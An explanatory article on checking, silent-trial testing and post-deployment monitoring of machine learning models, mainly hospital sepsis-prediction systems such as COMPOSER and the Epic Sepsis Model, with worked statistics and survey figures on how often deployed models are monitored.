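# Checks, Monitoring and Assurance for Machine Learning After the Model Is Built

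## What stands between a trained model and a system people can rely on?

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. This learned rule is called a **model**, and it turns an input into a prediction, score or text. Researchers usually judge a model on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training, and much published work ends when the model scores well on them.

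Hospitals, airlines and railways always use a model as part of a **deployed system**, which is the model together with the data feeds, software, equipment and people that produce and use its outputs. An accurate model can still do harm if a feed delivers yesterday's blood pressure or if nobody reads the model's warning. Engineers call a system **safety-critical** if its failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. For these systems they expect **assurance**, the work of producing evidence and arguments that justify confidence in the system.

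### One patient's record, from data feed to outcome

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body responds wrongly to an infection. It kills roughly 11 million people a year, and treatment helps more the sooner it starts. Since December 2022, the two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, which together see about 100,000 patients a year, have used the model COMPOSER to warn nurses of sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole path from a patient's record to the patient's care.

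The hospital's software sends a message whenever a patient arrives, moves or leaves, so the system always has a list of current patients. Once an hour, the system pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from the electronic record and passes them to the model. The model scores the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the training examples, because of a typing error or an unfamiliar kind of case, the software returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. This is called **abstention**, which means declining to give an output and passing the case to a person or another method.

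Someone must decide how high a patient's score has to be to justify alerting a nurse. Raising this threshold reduces false alerts but misses more patients who have the condition. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The San Diego team chose a threshold to give 80% sensitivity, and earlier work had found a positive predictive value of 20.1% at that level. On those figures, the system misses one septic patient in five, and about four in five of its alerts are false.

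Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a hypothetical department where 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 83% specificity flags 40 septic patients and about 160 others, so its positive predictive value is 20%. In a department where only 25 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same model's positive predictive value falls to about 11%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In practice, those can fall too, as they did when the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product.

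In San Diego, when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, an alert appears with the main factors behind the score. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The team chose to alert nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and may not have the right chart open. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in over half of cases and closed the chart without answering in about 6%.

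The last step is to check whether outcomes improved. In the first five months, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the researchers expected from a statistical model of the earlier period, a difference of about 22 lives. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, and staff training was introduced at the same time as the alert. The researchers did not measure how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, although both used the same model and alert.

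### Where a laboratory study stops

Most research on sepsis models evaluates only their risk scores, without setting a threshold, sending alerts or involving nurses. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, reviewed 34 studies and found that 31 were retrospective, meaning the researchers ran their models on old records. Fourteen used public datasets, often the same ones. All 34 reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.913, but Lee and colleagues calculated that a comparable model in a new setting could score anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983. They also found that high retrospective scores did not consistently lead to better outcomes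 for patients.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model could rank every patient correctly and still give risk estimates ten times too high, which would mislead any doctor who relied on them. **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% of them develop it. Many of the studies did not report calibration.

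*Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients* (Abbas, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies, of which only about five described live clinical use. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (Van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues, 2023) examined models that did reach clinical use and divided the work of getting them there into five steps: defining the problem, the retrospective study, a silent trial, a pilot, and a large trial or full roll-out. The median gap between publishing the retrospective study and publishing a study of the model in use was three years. Most of the studies of models in use did not report how accurate the model was in the hospital.

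A **silent trial** means running a model on live data without letting its outputs affect anyone. Duke University Hospital ran one for three months before launching its sepsis system in 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team used the time to reconcile changes in data formats and test the whole chain from data to screen. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. The team also considered the workload of the one nurse on duty when setting the threshold, and agreed on at most four high-risk alerts an hour. None of this work would have improved the model's score on held-out data. The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

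### The four stages of the life cycle

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), by researchers at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the University of York, is the fullest early survey of the subject. It divides the life of a model into four stages and lists the properties that an assurance argument needs from each.

| Stage | What engineers do | Properties they want |
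|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collect, clean, label and extend the data, and set some aside for verification | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
| Model learning | Choose a type of model and train it | Performant (good on the chosen measures), robust, reusable, interpretable |
| Model verification | Test the model on new inputs, or prove facts about it mathematically | Evidence that is comprehensive, relevant to the context, and comprehensible |
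| Model deployment | Build the model into a working system, monitor it and update it | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable |

The stages form a loop. A model that fails verification goes back for more data or more training, and records from daily use can become training data for the next version.

**Verification** is checking that a model meets its written requirements. **Validation** is checking that it does what is needed in the place where it will be used. Ashmore and colleagues point out that "validation" causes confusion between professions, because machine learning researchers also use the word for the repeated scoring of a model during training, which helps them tune it. A research paper can therefore describe a medical model as "validated" even though no hospital has tried it. Their survey has no stage named validation. It covers whether a model suits its place of use partly under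 data, since a collection of German road signs is no use for a car on British roads, and partly under deployment.

### Integration, monitoring and updating

Integration, one of the three activities in deployment, connects the model's inputs to real sensors or records and its outputs to whatever acts on them. It also protects the rest of the system from occasional wrong outputs. At Duke, the engineers left one of the model's two main mathematical components out of the first live version because doing so saved considerable effort and lost little accuracy. At first, the nurse who watched the screen telephoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on. The team soon improved the system, without changing the model, by having the watching nurse call the patient's bedside nurse directly.

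Monitoring can cover four things:

- Inputs. Software can check that each value lies within acceptable bounds before the model receives it.
- The environment. Engineers can check that the surroundings still match the assumptions they made in training. Duke did not train its model to detect sepsis in intensive care, so a check on which ward the patient is in would belong here.
- The model's internals. Radiation, for example, can flip a bit in a chip and silently alter the model's calculations.
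- Outputs. A simple checker, built to a high standard, can sit beside a model that cannot meet that standard.

Updating means changing the model after release and managing the change. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, a shorter guide for practitioners, expect some applications to need weekly or even nightly updates. Updates can also be large. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model to COMPOSER that reads doctors' and nurses' notes whenever the risk score falls in an uncertain middle range. On past records, the positive predictive value rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed (72.9% to 72.1%). Results were similar in six weeks of live use. But the new version also depends on free text, which can be incomplete when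 the system needs it, so the earlier checks cannot be assumed to apply. The old version's 72.9% sensitivity is also lower than the 80% for which the team had set the threshold. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so they do not prove that the model had decayed, but only repeated measurement could have revealed the gap.

The purpose of all this work is to produce a model with the three properties in the last row of the table. Whether a model is fit for purpose depends on the system it is used in, so a model that suits one system may be unfit for another. A model is tolerated if the wider system can handle its occasional errors, which requires detecting a wrong output and putting something acceptable in its place. Ashmore and colleagues regard such errors as unavoidable, since nobody can reasonably expect a learned model to be as reliable as conventional components. A model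 is adaptable if its owners can change it easily.

### One output, many outputs and the whole system

People use "monitoring" loosely for several jobs that differ in timescale and in what they can achieve.

Correcting a single output takes seconds and affects one patient. **Post-processing** is any step that changes, filters or withholds a model's output before it is used. For example, the San Diego system suppresses further alerts on a patient for eight hours once a nurse answers that there is no sign of infection. A **runtime monitor** is a component that checks inputs or outputs one by one while the system runs, such as the one that marks strange records as indeterminate. A **fallback** is the simpler or safer behaviour a system switches to when a runtime monitor detects a problem. In an emergency department, the fallback can be ordinary care without a score.

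**Post-deployment monitoring** measures a deployed system's behaviour over time and across many cases. It comes too late to help a patient who has already received a wrong score, but it can reveal problems that no single case would, such as a slow rise in missed diagnoses. The cause is often **distribution shift**, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. The San Diego team tracks the median of every input on a dashboard and recalculates sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. A plan agreed in advance triggers retraining if performance drops below set limits, but it had not done so by the time of the 2024 study.

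Measuring accuracy requires **ground truth**, the actual outcome to compare with a prediction, which is often known late or never. The San Diego researchers counted a case as sepsis only if the patient met criteria that included at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a prediction made on Monday can't be checked before Friday. Alerts can also change the outcome. Sendak and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt treatment for a patient who then never develops sepsis, and in the records that success looks the same as a false alarm.

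A **safety case** is a document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Runtime monitors and accuracy reports can supply evidence, but neither is enough to determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What was missing in 2019

Ashmore and colleagues found a great many methods for training models and a respectable number for integrating and monitoring them, often borrowed from conventional engineering. But only two of the twelve deployment methods they surveyed supported updating models. They suggested this might be because hardly any manufacturer yet had large numbers of autonomous systems in use. Retraining on data from daily operation also has no clear counterpart in older software practice, so there was little to borrow.

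They left six challenges open for deployment, and the sections that follow show how far later work has met them:

1. Detecting distribution shift in time. Most methods needed many new inputs before they could detect anything, and images or long patient records made the task harder.
2. Recording the right information for accident investigators, which means settling what to store, how often and for how long.
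3. Measuring how much confidence a particular output deserves.
4. Designing safety monitors that are strict enough to protect people yet loose enough to leave the model useful.
5. Knowing how independent several models really are. Engineers can run a few models side by side and combine their answers, but models trained on the same data may all fail on the same patient.
6. Managing a fleet. A manufacturer with thousands of cars or scanners in use may want to release an update gradually and measure its effects, and must then keep track of different versions running at once.

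## Why does a good test result not show that a model is safe in use?

A test score measures how a model performed on one set of records, against one definition of the right answer. A hospital or a carmaker needs to know how the model will perform on other cases, most of them in the future. The Epic Sepsis Model, which the US software company Epic supplies with its electronic health record, is a well-documented example of the gap between test scores and performance in use. Hundreds of hospitals already had it in 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

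### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

The first version of the model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the sum into a risk score. Epic developed and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's own documents, and data it reported with researchers from other health systems, gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

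The Michigan team ran an **external validation**, a test on patients from outside the group the developer used. They used records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%.

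The 12% follows from the other figures. Of every 1,000 stays, 66 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 33% of those, or 22. It also flagged 17% of the other 934, or 159. So 22 of the 181 flagged stays, or 12%, involved sepsis. Low sensitivity only partly explains this figure, because sepsis is uncommon. A model that caught all 66 cases at the same specificity would still have had a positive predictive value of only 29%.

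The researchers also checked how often an alert would have added to what doctors already knew. In 183 stays, the model flagged a septic patient who had not received antibiotics in time. These stays were 7% of the sepsis cases and one in 38 of the 6,971 flagged stays.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, as people whom staff might otherwise have missed. The threshold argument is weak, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but could not have raised sensitivity above 33%, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The tuning argument is stronger, as results from the second version suggest.

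Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, mention a later study that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

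The inputs probably contributed too. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses them can score well by reflecting that suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of the same product in which the AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, over predictions made before treatment began. AUROCs in published external validations of the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

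### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using live scores from the period just after each system switched it on. It outperformed the first version at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

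The sites still differed a good deal. The table gives each site's results at the cutoff score that caught 60% of its septic patients. The last column shows the share of septic encounters that the researchers excluded because the patient met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that first hour without a blood count.

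| Health system | Sepsis among encounters counted | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Positive predictive value | Septic encounters left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

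A hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of septic encounters, possibly far fewer. Even the 60% that it caught at Michigan leaves out the 30% of septic encounters that were excluded, and as a share of all septic encounters it is about 42%.

Michigan's results also show that a better model may change daily work very little. Sensitivity rose from 33% in the first Michigan study to 60% in the second, and specificity was 83% in both, but positive predictive value rose only from 12% to 13%, mostly because sepsis was rarer among the encounters in the second study. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model.

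This spread is normal for sepsis models. Lee and colleagues expected AUROCs between 0.660 and 0.983 in new settings. Repeated use of a few public datasets might have explained this wide range, so they recalculated it with only one study from each public dataset family. The range barely changed, to 0.683–0.985.

### How use differs from testing

Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a held-out score mainly describes performance on that source. Let *x* stand for a case's inputs and *y* for its outcome. The probability of meeting a given combination of the two is

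P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Distribution shift can alter either factor. The mix of cases, P(x), may change while each kind of patient carries the same risk as before. Or the risk itself, P(y | x), may change, so that the same blood pressure and temperature now mean something else. Retraining on recent cases can help with either, but a change in risk is harder to notice, because the inputs may look perfectly ordinary until the outcomes arrive.

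The simplest reason is that the test data may not represent the conditions in which the model is used. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first Epic model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, which are the hospitals with most to gain from a warning.

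The share of patients with the condition can also change quickly in one place. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that used chest X-rays. In the test data, 20.3% of examinations preceded a deterioration within 96 hours. When the developers ran the model silently on live patients in May and June 2020, the figure was 10.1%. As in the sepsis example, a fall like this lowers positive predictive value even if the model ranks patients as well as before.

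A model's inputs can fail when a sensor breaks, a cable comes loose, or a laboratory result arrives too late. The second Epic model's dependence on an early blood count is a mild but well-measured example. Hospitals differ in how fast they can draw and process blood, so the same model's coverage can be lower at one hospital than at another.

An adversary, someone who wants the model to fail, may alter its inputs. In a 2020 demonstration on a test site, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate. Because an adversary searches for the rare inputs that cause errors, the error rate on ordinary road signs is a poor guide to how the system will perform under attack.

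Working practices also change, often for reasons unrelated to the model. *From prediction to practice* describes a hospital's model for predicting which patients would miss a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) appointment. Its most informative input was the recorded reason for the appointment. For years, staff entered "None Given" in 13% to 15% of cases, but by the time the hospital put the model to use, that share had fallen to 5% to 6%. This improvement in record-keeping made the input less useful for prediction. Over a 13-month silent trial of 5,882 appointments, the AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in validation, and the researchers attributed the drop partly to such changes.

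The COVID-19 pandemic affected clinical models unevenly. The AUROC of one model that predicted hospital admission from the emergency department fell only from 0.856 to 0.826, according to *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that alerts from a sepsis model elsewhere rose by 43% and the hospital temporarily switched it off. A large change in the world does not always mean a large loss of accuracy, which is one reason to measure accuracy directly rather than infer it from the size of the change.

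Finally, people react to the model. The Duke team warned that successful treatment can make a correct alert look false, and this applies to any model that changes care. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation on 130,000 intensive care admissions in which a model's effect on care reduced its own accuracy in this way. Wong and colleagues warn that an alert can also help make itself look correct, because it may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders form part of the definition of sepsis.

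Using a model may also change people's own skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who had routinely used a model to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Without the model, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before its introduction. A single before-and-after study cannot establish that the model caused the decline. If it did, a hospital that switches off a faulty model would have to rely on doctors who have become worse at finding adenomas without it.

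### Equal scores, different models

The problems so far arise when a fixed model's surroundings change. A test score also may not show which of many possible models the developers have built.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process **underspecified** if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained sets of models with the same data and design, varying only the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes details such as a model's starting values. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease scored much alike on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The researchers found similar patterns in models that classify everyday images, process language and predict kidney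 injury from health records.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model calculates a patient's risk as

risk = a × x₁ + b × x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the patient has abnormal vital signs and x₂ is 1 if a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Both are otherwise 0. In the hospital that supplied the data, doctors order a culture for every patient with abnormal vital signs and for nobody else, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Then every model with a + b = 1 gives every patient the same score, and no test on that hospital's records can tell them apart. Now take the models to a hospital where cultures come a few hours later. For a patient with abnormal vital signs and no culture yet, the model with a = 1 and b = 0 gives a risk of 1. The model with a = 0 and b = 1 gives a risk of 0.

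More held-out data from the first hospital would not help the developers choose between the models. They need either data in which the two inputs vary separately or a reason to rule out one of the models. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check particular requirements, such as working with an unfamiliar camera, on data selected for the purpose. Their results also apply to updates, because retraining with the same method and data can produce a model that matches the old score but behaves differently in use. Developers therefore have to repeat the stress tests on the new model, even if the old model passed them.

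### How much a clean record can prove

Even if the test data represent conditions of use perfectly and the model makes no mistakes on them, its failure rate in use could still be above zero, and we can calculate how high it could be.

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

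(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were any higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or about 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 333 |
| 275 million | about 1.09 in 100 million |

A model that fails once in every 33 cases could still pass a hundred trials without a failure. The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. There were then about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile counts as a trial, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death,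 which would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would have to cover roughly 435 million miles to reach the same conclusion.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and in practice most of them are too generous:

- The trials are independent. A thousand miles along the same sunny motorway tell engineers much less than a thousand miles chosen at random.
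- The failure rate is the same throughout, and the trials reflect the conditions of use. The bound gives no protection against distribution shift.
- Someone notices every failure. This is reasonable for road deaths and doubtful for missed diagnoses.
- The model does not change. Strictly, each software update starts the count again, unless the engineers can argue that the earlier evidence still applies.

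Testing alone is therefore too slow for very rare failures. Developers also need other evidence, such as tests aimed at known hazards, or limits elsewhere in the system on what a wrong output can do. Common failures need far less testing. A few hundred local cases are enough to expose a model that is wrong a tenth of the time, and many of the failures described above were at least that frequent.

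### Local validation and the silent trial

**Local validation** means testing a model on data from the place where it will be used. A hospital can begin with its own past records, which is fast and puts no patient at risk. But old records are tidier than live ones because they include results that arrived late and corrections staff made later. A silent trial removes this advantage because the model has only the data available at the time.

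Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, tested the second Epic model this way before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues describe the process, which went roughly as follows.

1. Settle the question. The team chose to study adults in nine hospitals, calculated how many cases they needed, and selected three established definitions of sepsis.
2. Fit the model to the site. They matched each input to the corresponding field in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.
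3. Run it out of sight. From 17 March to 31 August 2024, the model scored patients every 15 minutes. The software stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians, and the team left the model unchanged throughout.
4. Establish what happened. Database queries identified the patients who had developed sepsis, and the team read 35 randomly chosen records to check that the queries were right.
5. Compare scores with outcomes. Across 198,494 encounters the AUROC was 0.89, slightly better than the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from its own three sites. The team also calculated it week by week and found no decline.
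6. Choose a threshold and count the work. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, sensitivity was 82% and positive predictive value 11%. The model flagged 21% of encounters. That works out at about 250 a day across the nine hospitals, of which some 29 involved sepsis.

The last step is the most likely to change a hospital's decision, because a hospital can't tell from an AUROC of 0.89 that 250 patients a day would be flagged. The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. Under the other two definitions it was 0.94 and 0.85, a difference of 0.09. In addition, 68% of the encounters were emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most of them were at very low risk and easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75.

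Mass General Brigham's trial found that a model worked about as well as its maker had said, but a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found one that did not work at all. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built a model to predict from ultrasound images whether a baby's swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-out images, it reached an AUROC of 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Between August and December 2020, they ran it on 523 new kidney images while the doctors carried on as usual, unaware of its predictions. The AUROC was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 0%, because the model marked every kidney as needing surgery.

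The team considered several explanations. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC to only 0.51. The cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, which lose a little detail in compression, and the new ones were PNG files, which do not. Putting the new images through the same cropping and adjustment steps had no effect, but saving them as JPEG files and loading them again raised the AUROC to 0.85. A radiologist would hardly have noticed the difference between the two formats. Testing on a random split of the original data could not have revealed the problem, because every image in it was a JPEG.

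Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, on 711 images from 202 patients. The AUROC rose back to 0.91, but specificity was 54%, so the model still wrongly flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. They also checked results by group and reported 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. That trial included only six images of girls' obstructed kidneys. By the exact form of the bound above, six successes out of six are compatible with a model that misses up to 39% of such cases, and some of the six images may have come from the same child.

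No agreed standard exists for running a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods still vary, and it cites another review that found no formal guidance. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, researchers call for international guidelines. Until these exist, a supplier may use "silent trial" to mean anything from an investigation like Toronto's to a few weeks of checking that the software runs.

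### What a silent trial cannot show

Nobody sees the model's outputs in a silent trial, so it cannot show how people will use them or whether they will ignore them. Amusa and colleagues describe alerts based on the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system for spotting patients who are getting worse, at two Duke University hospitals. The software issued 175,357 alerts in a year, with more than 100 a day for some patients, and nurses ignored 86% of them. The study found no significant effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. A silent trial could have predicted the number of alerts, which would have worried a sensible team, but it could not have measured how many the nurses would ignore.

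People may also fail to benefit from correct outputs. Sánchez discusses a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%, so anyone who had tested only the model would have expected a large improvement. The trial used written cases and a model that is now old, so the exact figures matter less than the large gap between the model's score and that of the doctors who used it.

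Surveys supply a little of the missing evidence. In Toronto, 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported the use of AI in their child's care, and staff needed less than a minute to get a prediction. Such findings can show that nobody wants a tool or has time for it, but they are weak evidence of how a surgeon will act when a prediction conflicts with the surgeon's own judgment.

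A silent trial also cannot show that patients do better. Dutta and colleagues say this about their own results, and *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials to prepare for prospective studies, ideally randomised, that measure patients' outcomes. The measured accuracy may also change once staff begin to respond to the model's output, which is a reason to release a model in stages and keep measuring afterwards.

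Silent testing also has a practical limit, mostly when one model replaces another. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study already used the first Epic model for alerts when the second arrived. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but that would have meant turning off a warning system that staff were using to care for patients. They compared the two after the switch, when the new model's alerts were already reaching the wards.

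## How common are checks after deployment, and why are they left out?

Once a silent trial ends and staff start to use the model, post-deployment monitoring is the main way an organisation learns whether the model still works. In surveys of how much monitoring software practitioners and hospitals do, the headline figures range from about 42% to 79%, largely because the surveys count different things.

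### How many models does anyone monitor?

Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, report a survey of people who build software containing machine learning models. Between January and April 2022, 188 people in 25 countries completed it. One question was what percentage of deployed projects have a model that someone monitors, and 160 people answered it.

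| Share of deployed projects with a monitored model | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 33% |
| 20–40% | 21% |
| 40–60% | 19% |
| 60–80% | 8% |
| 80–100% | 19% |

The commonest answer was under 20%, yet almost a fifth of respondents put the share at 80% or more. Placing every respondent at the middle of their bracket gives an average of

(0.33 × 10) + (0.21 × 30) + (0.19 × 50) + (0.08 × 70) + (0.19 × 90) ≈ 42%

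The true average could be from 32% to 52%, depending on where people's answers fell within each bracket. It is also an average over people, not models, so an engineer who has seen two projects counts as much as one who has seen fifty.

The researchers sent the questionnaire to partner companies and posted it on social media, and many of the answers came from Brazil. The results are therefore only a rough guide to the whole industry. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports the same 188 responses in more detail, so it does not independently confirm the results.

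The American Hospital Association surveyed US hospitals about their computer systems from April to September 2024. Among hospitals with predictive models in their electronic health records, 79% said they monitored at least some of the models after putting them into use, including 58% that monitored most or all. Another 18% did not know, which leaves about 3% that said they monitored none.

Two research teams analysed the same survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also reports 58%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports 53%, probably because it also includes hospitals whose models run outside the health record.

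The difference between 79% and 58% matters because a hospital that monitors only one model still counts as monitoring "at least some". If two hospitals have ten models each, and one monitors a single model while the other monitors nine, both count towards the 79% but only the second counts towards the 58%. Neither figure gives the share of models that hospitals monitor, which the practitioner survey tried to estimate.

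Among practitioners, 27% said that more than 60% of their projects had monitoring, and another 19% put the share between 40% and 60%. So between 27% and 46% of practitioners reported monitoring for most projects, while 58% of hospitals reported it for most models. Hospitals may monitor more, but the practitioners answered two years earlier and worked in many industries, which could also explain the gap.

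### What people's own reports leave out

The hospital survey asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated on its own data, and one of the options was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that checked each model once, six months after launch, could truthfully answer "all models", and so could the San Diego team, which recalculates its sepsis model's accuracy every two weeks. The answers therefore do not show how often a hospital checks its models, what it measures, or whether anybody acts on the results.

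The person who answers the AHA survey may not know how the hospital's models are monitored. The AHA asks for whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, who may never have seen a particular model's results. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The increase may partly reflect a change in who answered, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model is unlikely to know much about how the model is monitored.

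About half of the hospitals did not respond to the 2024 survey. Huang and colleagues found that non-respondents were more often small, rural and outside any health system, and such hospitals use fewer models. Both research teams gave extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond. This corrects for size and location, but not for hospitals that didn't respond because they had nothing good to report. AHA (2025) has since issued another questionnaire, so the 2024 figures may be out of date.

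In a newer survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), 77% of 91 practitioners in 11 countries said they monitor machine learning systems in use. This is another high figure, but it again includes any monitoring at all. Only 47% of respondents mainly used automated methods, while 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on users to report problems, and 2% combined methods.

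In the same survey, three-quarters of the people who monitored had encountered a problem in a live system, compared with about half of those who did not. The monitored systems were not necessarily worse, since some people probably began monitoring after a failure and others discovered failures through monitoring. An organisation that reports no problems may therefore not have looked for any.

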